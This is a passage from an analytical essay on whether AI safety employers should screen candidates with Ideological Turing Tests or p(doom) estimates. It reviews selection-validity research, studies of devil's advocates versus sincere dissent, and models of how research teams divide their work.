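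Finally, a candidate can easily choose a number to suit the employer. Amodei's estimate is public, so an applicant to Anthropic who wanted to seem like-minded could say 15 percent. The applicant would have a strong financial incentive to do so. Axios reported that Aline Lerner, who founded an interview-preparation company, described candidates' reasoning to Bloomberg as spending a few thousand dollars to earn $200,000 more. Anthropic suggests that candidates have Claude write them a study guide to AI safety concepts and the company's research. People can cheat on an ITT too, but someone who studies for one honestly learns something about the opposing view, which they wouldn't by picking a convenient number.

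### How well established tests predict performance

Criterion validity is the correlation between a test score and the outcome the test is meant to predict. It is 0 if the score is useless and 1 if it predicts perfectly. For decades employers relied on a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter. In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded that the usual tests remain useful but predict job performance considerably less well than people had thought. Their 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, compares the two sets of estimates.

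| Method | Validity, 1998 estimate | Validity, 2022 estimate | Level that about 90% of settings exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |

The estimates fell mainly because of a change to a statistical correction. Employers can observe job performance only in the people they hire. If they hire people for their high scores, those scores will all be similar, and the correlation between scores and performance will look weaker than it would among all applicants. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upward. Earlier reviews took the size of the adjustment from studies that followed applicants into the job and applied it to studies that tested existing employees, which make up about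 80 percent of the total. Existing employees' scores usually vary almost as much as applicants' scores, so the adjustment was far too large.

The revision's critics include Oh, Le and Roth, who identified conditions in which a substantial adjustment is right even for existing employees. Sackett and colleagues replied that this requires an employer who hired no more than about 10 percent of applicants, using a method that correlates above 0.70 with the test under study. They considered this implausible for the average study. Other critics object that the estimate for cognitive ability ignores job complexity. Both criticisms could apply to an AI lab, where the work is complex and few applicants are hired, so cognitive ability may predict performance better there than the estimate of 0.31 suggests. But Griebe and colleagues reviewed 113 studies from this century and got a lower estimate of 0.23,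 which Sackett and colleagues accept as an update to their own.

Validity also varies widely between settings. Structured interviews have the highest average, but their validity ranges from about 0.18 to 0.66 even excluding the top and bottom tenths. None of the figures is specific to AI researchers, so a lab can use them only as a rough guide.

Sackett and colleagues conclude that tests that sample the work itself predict job performance better, on average, than tests of a general trait. An ITT that asks a candidate to write as a pessimist comes close to sampling the work of a safety reviewer who has to answer pessimists' objections. For a programmer, the result is at best a sign of a trait such as open-mindedness, and Brand and colleagues doubt that a person is equally open-minded about every subject.

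### Holding the ITT to the same standard

No published study appears to link ITT scores to performance in any job or to the quality of anyone's research, so it is unknown whether the scores predict either. Brand and colleagues compared passing with people's attitudes toward their opponents, and Gamba and colleagues compared it with changes in feelings and opinions. There also appears to be no study relating stated probabilities of catastrophe to job performance.

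The closest evidence comes from questionnaires that measure "actively open-minded thinking" by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "Changing your mind is a sign of weakness". Brand and colleagues report that people who score as more open-minded also tend to do better on critical-thinking tasks and to judge the quality of an argument independently of whether they agree with it. This makes it plausible that people who take opposing views seriously also reason better. But Brand and colleagues also cite a 2020 analysis that found no set of items in a 41-item version of the questionnaire that could validly rank individuals. Job applicants would also know which answers look good. Brand and colleagues developed their ITT partly to avoid relying on self-reports, but they didn't test whether it predicts critical thinking.

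The unknown validity matters a great deal. Suppose an employer hires the top 10 percent of applicants by test score. In a bell-shaped distribution, these people score on average 1.755 standard deviations above the mean, and their expected job performance is

expected gain = validity × 1.755

This gain is in standard deviations of performance, relative to hiring at random. A validity of 0.1 gives a gain of about 0.18, which would put the average hire at roughly the 57th percentile of all applicants. A validity of 0.4, about that of a structured interview, gives a gain of 0.70, or roughly the 76th percentile. Nobody currently knows which validity is closer to that of an ITT.

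An unreliable test is less likely to reach the higher figure, because random error reduces a correlation in proportion to the square root of the test's reliability. Suppose a perfect measure of how well applicants understand pessimists would correlate 0.4 with their performance as safety reviewers. Scores on five essays, with the reliability of 0.68 assumed earlier, would then correlate 0.33 with performance. Scores on two supervised essays, with a reliability of 0.46, would correlate 0.27. A stated probability also contains error, since the answer can depend on how the employer words the question or what the candidate has just been reading.

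The ITT would also have to add something to the tests that the employer already uses. If the existing process has validity r₁, the ITT has validity r₂ and the two correlate at r₁₂, the best combination of them has validity

R = √[(r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)]

Suppose the existing interviews and work tests together have a validity of 0.5 and the ITT has 0.2. If the two are unrelated, the combined validity is 0.54, and the gain in job performance from hiring the top 10 percent rises from 0.88 to 0.95 standard deviations. If they correlate at 0.4, the combined validity is still 0.5, so the ITT adds nothing. Some overlap is likely, because essays about AI risk require writing ability and knowledge of AI, which the other tests already measure. Sackett and colleagues similarly found that dropping a cognitive ability test from a set of six common measures lowered the combined validity only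 from 0.61 to 0.56.

Even a useful ITT might take too much time. The essay version needs about 12 hours of expert time per applicant, or 48 hours for the company with four applicants. The best of four applicants scores on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from hiring that person is 0.10 standard deviations with a validity of 0.1 and 0.41 with a validity of 0.4. The applicants would also spend most of a day writing, possibly on top of a two-day trial like METR's. Adding a single question to an existing work test would take much less time. An applicant who has just designed an evaluation could write the objection that a pessimist would raise to it, and two or three pessimists could say whether they would make that objection. One short answer isn't reliable enough to rank people, but it could show that someone has no idea what the other side would say.

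The ITT is still clearly the better choice for an employer who wants to know about cognitive range, because people with the same p(doom) can differ widely in their range. A skeptic who writes five convincing essays as a pessimist, unaided and on unfamiliar questions, must know at least some of the pessimists' case.

There is also reason to expect the ITT to predict performance better, at least for some jobs, because the employer knows which result is preferable. A safety reviewer who understands the pessimists is more useful than an otherwise identical one who doesn't. To choose between candidates by their p(doom), the employer would have to know whether 2 percent or 20 percent is closer to the truth, which the field disagrees about. In practice, an employer who does this will mostly hire people who agree with him.

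### Who would lose

Established hiring methods differ in fairness as well as validity. In the studies that Sackett and colleagues compiled, White test takers outscored Black test takers by an average of 0.79 standard deviations on cognitive ability tests, 0.67 on work samples and 0.54 on job knowledge tests, but only 0.23 in structured interviews. Nobody appears to have measured such gaps for an ITT. A written ITT that requires specialized knowledge looks more like a job knowledge test than an interview, so its gap may not be small.

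People who write in a second language could do badly even if they understand the opposing view. A judge may take an unusual phrase as a sign that the writer is an impostor, especially if the real pessimists on the panel all write fluent English. Newcomers and outsiders could also do badly, because they may never have heard the terms that pessimists use every day.

Field's survey shows how common this is, even among experts. In it, 63 percent of the experts, and 70 percent of academics, had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the prediction that advanced AI systems with different goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. (The survey's abstract gives the share who had heard of the term as only 21 percent, which is inconsistent with this.) Only 2 percent of the experts were that unfamiliar with logistic regression, a basic statistical method. A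 third had at most heard of the alignment problem.

The people least concerned about catastrophe also knew the fewest of these terms. A skeptic at a university would therefore tend to start at a disadvantage to one at a safety organization, who hears the terms from colleagues. This is partly fair, since someone who has never encountered instrumental convergence probably doesn't know the pessimists' case very well. But a skeptic could learn the term in five minutes, and the company might reject an excellent reviewer for not having done so. Anthropic has particular reason to avoid this, since it reports that about half of its technical staff had no previous experience in machine learning and tells applicants that it doesn't care where they learned their skills.

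One of the two defenses against this in the design described earlier is the own-voice control, which could reveal that a second-language writer's low score reflects his English. But it can't show that he understands pessimists, so he still doesn't get the chance a fluent applicant has to demonstrate his range. The control also does little for newcomers, because someone can write a convincing skeptical essay without any of the vocabulary he would need to write as a pessimist.

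The other defense is to use prompts that resemble the job and to supply a summary of the facts and a glossary. This helps newcomers more, because they don't need to know the terms in advance. It also makes the test easier to justify to those who fail, since a reviewer will have to answer objections like those in the prompts at work. But Sackett and colleagues point out that job knowledge tests and work samples don't suit entry-level jobs whose skills people learn after they are hired. If the company would teach new reviewers the pessimists' case in their first month anyway, testing them on it beforehand mostly rewards people who already belong to the circles where it is discussed.

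The pessimists' best-known essay, already suggested as a defense against recitation, would reduce both problems further if every applicant got it a week before the test. They would all have a chance to learn the view, so the result would depend more on how well they could reason from it. Applicants with more free time would still have an advantage. For second-language writers, the questionnaire is probably fairer than writing essays. The company should give it to everyone, rather than only to people with weak English, so that it compares applicants on the same test.

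The ITT is fairer than a culture interview in one respect, because its judges don't know an applicant's name, university or accent, just as Epoch's graders don't know whose assessment they are reading. An interviewer knows who is talking and may prefer people who resemble him.

Selecting applicants by their stated probability of catastrophe would exclude people more directly, before anyone had looked at their work. A company might still want to do this for a job that requires commitment to preventing catastrophe, but it should recognize that it is choosing people for their beliefs and that applicants know this.

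### Jobs in which rival views are part of the work

The case for an ITT is strongest in policy, research strategy and grantmaking, where people regularly have to explain positions they don't share. For example, a policy analyst who wants mandatory safety tests for new models will meet legislators who have heard from the other side. He needs to understand why people as worried about AI as he is, and not only skeptics, might oppose regulation. In the interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety*, seven experts emphasized regulation as a way to prevent catastrophe, but two others said they weren't enthusiastic about it.

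Grantmakers face similar disagreements about research. Six of the experts considered mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer neural networks, one of the most promising directions, while two took a negative view of it. Evan Hubinger believed it was the only way to rule out deception by a model against its developers. Others regarded it as a gamble, because neural networks may have no internal structure that people can understand. A foundation could ask an applicant who shares Hubinger's opinion to write a critic's rejection of an interpretability proposal, and have real critics judge it. The applicant would be tested on something he might have to do in his work. The foundation would probably also find judges more easily than the company that needed 24 committed pessimists, since it could ask researchers it already funds.

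The disagreement in this example is about interpretability, not about whether AI will cause a catastrophe. A grantmaker who deals only with people who fear AI may seldom need to imitate a skeptic, and a policy analyst may seldom need to imitate Yudkowsky. Because pass rates vary by topic, passing a test on one disagreement is weak evidence that someone would pass on another. The employer should therefore use the view that the new employee will encounter most often for the test, even if it isn't the most famous one.

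These jobs also tend to rely on conversational interviews, so the simplest improvement may be to add structure. The interviewer could give every applicant the same two objections, ask them to reply as an opponent would, and score the replies against a guide written with real opponents. This would take perhaps 20 minutes. Such questions might not have the 0.42 validity of structured interviews in general, but they would avoid one weakness of unstructured interviews, which is that each applicant gets different questions.

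The ITT is of little use in hiring for most engineering jobs. Someone who builds the software that runs METR's evaluations needs to write reliable code, which a work test measures directly. An hour spent imitating a pessimist would be better spent on another programming task. The ITT is also of little use in hiring a researcher for a narrow technical assignment, who can do excellent work without having to explain why others think it is pointless.

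The line between these jobs isn't always clear. Anthropic says its engineers do a lot of research and have as much influence on the company's direction as anyone else. An engineer who helps decide which safety problems to pursue needs to understand the people who would choose differently. But he may not help make those decisions until he has been at the company for some time, and by then his colleagues can see how he handles disagreement in real decisions. The company could leave the ITT out when it hires him and use it only if he later applies to lead a research program.

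## Can one person who argues both sides replace people who disagree?

A company could hire only people who pass an ITT and still end up with a team that agrees about nearly everything. Each member can explain opposing views well, but the team's variety depends on how much their actual beliefs and priorities differ.

Suppose ten pessimists want to catch AI models that misbehave in secret. They can study a model's internals, or they can build monitoring and access limits around it, as skeptics tend to prefer. All ten think studying internals is more promising, but each does very well on an ITT, arguing for monitoring so well that skeptics take him for one of their own. If each works on what he thinks is most promising, all ten will study internals and nobody will work on monitoring, just as if they had never read a skeptic.

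### Averaging one person's estimates

The team could try to make up for its lack of skeptics by having members think like skeptics when they make forecasts. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (2016) explains that the average of many people's guesses usually beats one person's guess, because individual errors partly cancel out. Averaging two guesses by the same person also helps, but less. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018), in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*, found that even averaging many guesses by one person hardly ever beat averaging two guesses by different people.

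This happens because a person tends to repeat his own mistakes. If the errors of any two guesses correlate at r, the average of k guesses has a mean squared error of

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

relative to a single guess. Suppose r is 0.6 for guesses by the same person and 0.2 for guesses by different people. Two guesses by one person reduce the error to 80 percent, and no number of further guesses can bring it below 60 percent. Two people who guess once each get to 60 percent immediately.

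A second guess helps more if it differs from the first, and one way to make it differ resembles an ITT. Behavioral Scientist's *Tap into the Wisdom of Your ‘Inner Crowd’* describes experiments in which people made their second guess from the perspective of someone they disagreed with. This could improve the average of the two guesses, but it made the average worse when the true answer was near the end of the scale. For example, when asked what percentage of American adults own a cell phone (the answer was 95), people who took the opposing perspective often made an extreme second guess. Estimates of p(doom) are often near an end of the scale too. If the true figure is close to either Yudkowsky's 99.5 percent or the 0.12 percent that FRI's skeptics gave, a forecaster who is already about right would do better not to average in a guess from an opponent's perspective.

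### Assigned and sincere dissent

Teams sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the prevailing opinion whether or not he believes the objections. The Catholic Church created the post in 1587 to argue against candidates for sainthood and eliminated it in 1983. When the Church later considered Mother Teresa, it heard from the writer Christopher Hitchens, who believed she was a fraud. The social psychologist Charlan Nemeth tells this story in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). She had doubted for years that devil's advocates could replace real critics, and began testing this in 1998.

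In her first experiment, participants sat in groups of four, separated by partitions, and used computers to discuss how much compensation an injured person should get. They all favored less than $150,000. The messages they saw from the others were preprogrammed, and in some groups one supposed member argued for a much larger sum. Some participants believed this was the member's real opinion, while others believed the experimenter had asked the member to play devil's advocate. Although the arguments were identical, people who thought the dissent was sincere had more thoughts of their own and considered both sides, while those facing a devil's advocate came up with more reasons why they had been right.

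Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then tested whether a better devil's advocate would help. Groups of four discussed a management problem for eight rounds. The dissenter, an accomplice typing from a script, was one of the following:

- a person who sincerely disagreed with the group;
- a devil's advocate whose own opinion nobody knew;
- a devil's advocate who was known to agree with the group;
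- a devil's advocate who was known to believe the objections.

Afterward, participants listed as many solutions to the problem as they could. Those who had faced the sincere dissenter produced more solutions, and more creative ones, than those who had faced a devil's advocate. The kind of devil's advocate made no difference. Even one who believed the position and used the same words as the sincere dissenter was less stimulating, apparently just because the experimenter had assigned the role.

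This weakens the case for a company using its best ITT performers as substitute skeptics. Passing shows that someone can make the other side's arguments well. That could help with one weakness of devil's advocates, who may offer superficial objections because they don't believe them, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). But the arguments in Nemeth's scripts were already equally good, so a pessimist who argued exactly like a skeptic might still have less influence on colleagues who knew he was acting.

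However, the "sincere" dissenter was also acting, without the participants knowing. The experiments therefore show what happens when people believe dissent is sincere, and an unsuspected impostor should have the same effect. Roccia managed this for a week on Open Borders, where his allies argued seriously with a position he didn't hold, but a company could hardly deceive its own researchers for years.

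The experiments also measured thoughts and solutions, not whether groups made the right decision, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the 2001 study. The closest support comes from *Productive conflict in group decision making* (2002), an experiment with 201 employees and managers in groups of three. In some groups everyone already preferred the same option, while others had a minority who really disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. Groups that agree tend to look mainly for information that supports their choice. Real disagreement reduced this tendency more than a devil's advocate did, and the groups' confidence helped explain the difference.

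Other research is more favorable to devil's advocates. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, summarize more than 20 years of studies as showing that groups perform better with a devil's advocate than when they follow an expert's advice without any conflict. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, because a devil's advocate can be better than no dissent but worse than a sincere dissenter. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied groups that repeatedly decided whether to keep putting money into a losing option. Groups with both real disagreement and a devil's advocate did less of this losing investment. A team with a few real skeptics might therefore still benefit from asking a pessimist to argue the skeptics' case.

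### Why sincerity might matter

Nemeth offers several explanations in Spirituality & Health. Colleagues can't persuade a devil's advocate to change his mind, so they have less reason to engage with him, and they can't tell how his words relate to his beliefs. A sincere dissenter persists and risks being disliked, and his willingness to take that risk suggests that he might have a good reason.

Persistence and better arguments can't explain the results of her experiments, because every dissenter followed the same script. They could matter a lot at work, though. A skeptic who thinks his team is wasting two years has a reason to run another test after everyone else has lost interest, while a pessimist who argued the skeptics' case can forget about it the next day.

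Nemeth makes an exception for role-playing that takes real effort. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, she describes an investment company whose staff, after deciding to buy a stock, spend several days writing pages on why the decision is wrong and then answer questions about them. She calls this "like a clone of authentic dissent." It resembles the supervised essays and questioning suggested earlier for an ITT. But she is describing one company's practice, not an experiment, and the exercise mainly affects the person who writes the memo. In the study by Gamba and colleagues, the students who wrote for the opposite side also changed their own opinions, but this is little evidence of whether their peers would have changed theirs.

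If playing a role were enough, a language model could do it without taking up anyone's time. The evidence is mixed. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* reports that a model acting as devil's advocate improved groups' decisions on risk-prediction tasks under the right conditions. But *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, quotes a finding by Chiang and colleagues that their devil's advocate did little to help groups use AI advice appropriately when its main goal was to challenge the majority.

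### Dividing the research

Even if the ten pessimists had perfect discussions, they might all choose the same project. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, shows why this can be a mistake even if they are right about which project is better. He gives the example of Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have proved that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory anyway. Kitcher allows that du Toit may have been irrational, but he thinks the field was better off with him than if everyone had given up.

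Kitcher, a philosopher of science, uses a simple model to compare ways of dividing a workforce. In one version, the chance that a project succeeds with n people is

p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited staff and k determines how quickly extra people help. He assumes that at most one of the two projects can succeed. With N people in total, the best number to assign to the first project is

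n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose studying internals has a p of 50 percent, monitoring has a p of 30 percent, and k is 0.3. For ten people the formula gives 5.9, so six should study internals and four should work on monitoring.

| Studying internals | Building monitoring | Chance that either project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 48% |
| 7 | 3 | 62% |
| 6 | 4 | 63% |
| 5 | 5 | 62% |

The tenth person studying internals adds almost nothing, while the first person working on monitoring adds nearly eight percentage points. But with these numbers, everyone should study internals if monitoring is less than about a twentieth as promising.

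None of this requires the researchers to disagree. Kitcher distinguishes believing a theory from pursuing it, and a manager could assign four pessimists to monitoring. Ambition could have a similar effect. Suppose there is a prize for solving the problem, and everyone on the successful project has an equal chance of winning it. If all ten people study internals, each has a 4.8 percent chance of winning, but the first to move to monitoring would have a 7.8 percent chance. People would keep moving until seven were studying internals and three were working on monitoring, which is close to the best split. The pessimists' ability to argue both sides would be useful here, because they would be working on an approach they hadn't chosen and would need to understand why its supporters expect it to succeed.

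Kitcher also describes a case in which ambition fails to draw people to a project, because the project makes little progress until several people have joined and nobody gains by moving there alone. He suggests that the head of a laboratory could solve this by moving a whole group at once. Committed believers are another solution, since they would start work on monitoring without waiting for others to join.

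Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, models scientists who choose between options such as two treatments for ulcers. Each scientist uses the option they think best and learns from their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from. A run of misleading results can persuade everyone to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody produces the data that would correct the mistake. In the 1950s, an influential study convinced researchers that bacteria couldn't live in the stomach, and decades passed before others showed that bacteria cause ulcers. A few stubborn believers in the bacterial theory could have kept testing it.

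Zollman found that either extreme beliefs or limited information can preserve this kind of diversity for long enough. If scientists have both, they never agree on the truth. This is a realistic danger in the debate over AI risk, where a confident pessimist and a confident skeptic may also read different forums. The ITT can't create diversity, but it could help here because someone who can reason as the other side does is more likely to see why that side's latest result should worry them.

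Both models leave out some of what makes AI risk difficult. Kitcher assumes that scientists recognize a correct answer when they find one and agree on each project's chances of success, which he admits is an idealization. But pessimists and skeptics might not agree that a monitoring system works, because a more capable model could defeat it later. Zollman's scientists learn from repeated trials, which are possible for monitoring but not for human extinction. In practice, according to *The Diversity Gap*, quantitative studies sometimes find that diversity improves what groups learn, but often find no effect or a negative one.

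### When disagreement isn't enough

A team of six pessimists and four skeptics can still fail to benefit from its mix of views if its members don't understand each other's positions. Someone has to review the monitoring project, explain its results to people who study internals, and decide whether a complaint about it is fair. A pessimist who can't explain why anyone would build monitoring is poorly suited to these tasks, but one who can pass as a skeptic could do them without changing his mind. Collins did something similar when he questioned Barish about detector noise, though he wasn't a physicist.

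In *Group-level integrative complexity*, Brodbeck, Kugler and colleagues (2021) asked groups of four students to write a joint statement on a complicated political issue and rated each statement on a seven-point scale. A statement that recognizes only one legitimate view gets a 1, one that accepts several gets a 3, and one that also explains how they are related gets a 5. Disagreement helped groups recognize more views, but to connect those views they also needed a structured discussion. Two students began, the others joined one at a time, and before each newcomer entered, the group had to summarize what everyone had said. Groups that had both disagreement and this procedure scored highest.

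But the groups whose members disagreed did no better than the best of every four students who worked alone. On this measure, one able person could match such a group. An ITT might help an employer identify that person, but nobody has tested whether passing one predicts a high score. The scale measures how people relate different views. It doesn't show whether their conclusions are correct, or whether the best student would have spent two years on a project he thought second-best.

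Dissenters can also fail to understand the majority. Suppose the only skeptic on a team thinks pessimists expect robots to become angry. His colleagues will spend their meetings correcting him and may stop listening before he mentions a real flaw in their work. Nemeth would reply that dissent makes people think more widely even when it is wrong. But her dissenters read from the researchers' scripts, so her experiments didn't test dissent from people who misunderstood the majority. The team's attitude matters too. *Minority Dissent and Social Acceptance in Collaborative Learning Groups* reports that groups can benefit more from dissent when their members feel socially accepted.

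### Measuring a team's views and its range

A stated p(doom) is more useful for describing a team than for choosing between two applicants. If all ten members of a team give figures between 60 and 80 percent, an employer can see that their estimates are similar without knowing which is closest to the truth. Because people can give similar figures for different reasons, the employer should also ask about a few cruxes and which project each person would fund. The answers should be anonymous, or people may shift theirs toward what they think their manager believes.

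ITT results show whether team members can use the variety of views they already have. If the pessimists can't pass as skeptics and the skeptics can't pass as pessimists, the team needs debates or a mediator before it needs more variety. If everyone passes but would fund the same project, practicing opposing arguments won't help much. The manager should reserve staff and money for the neglected project or hire someone who believes in it.

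In the example, an eleventh pessimist who joined the others in studying internals would raise the chance of success from 47.5 to 48.2 percent, however well he could imitate a skeptic. A real skeptic working alone on monitoring would raise it to 55.3 percent. The formula gives the same figure for a pessimist assigned to monitoring, but the skeptic is probably less likely to drop the project after a bad first year. The skeptic would be the better hire even if he imitated pessimists only moderately well, as long as he understood his colleagues well enough to object to what they actually believe.
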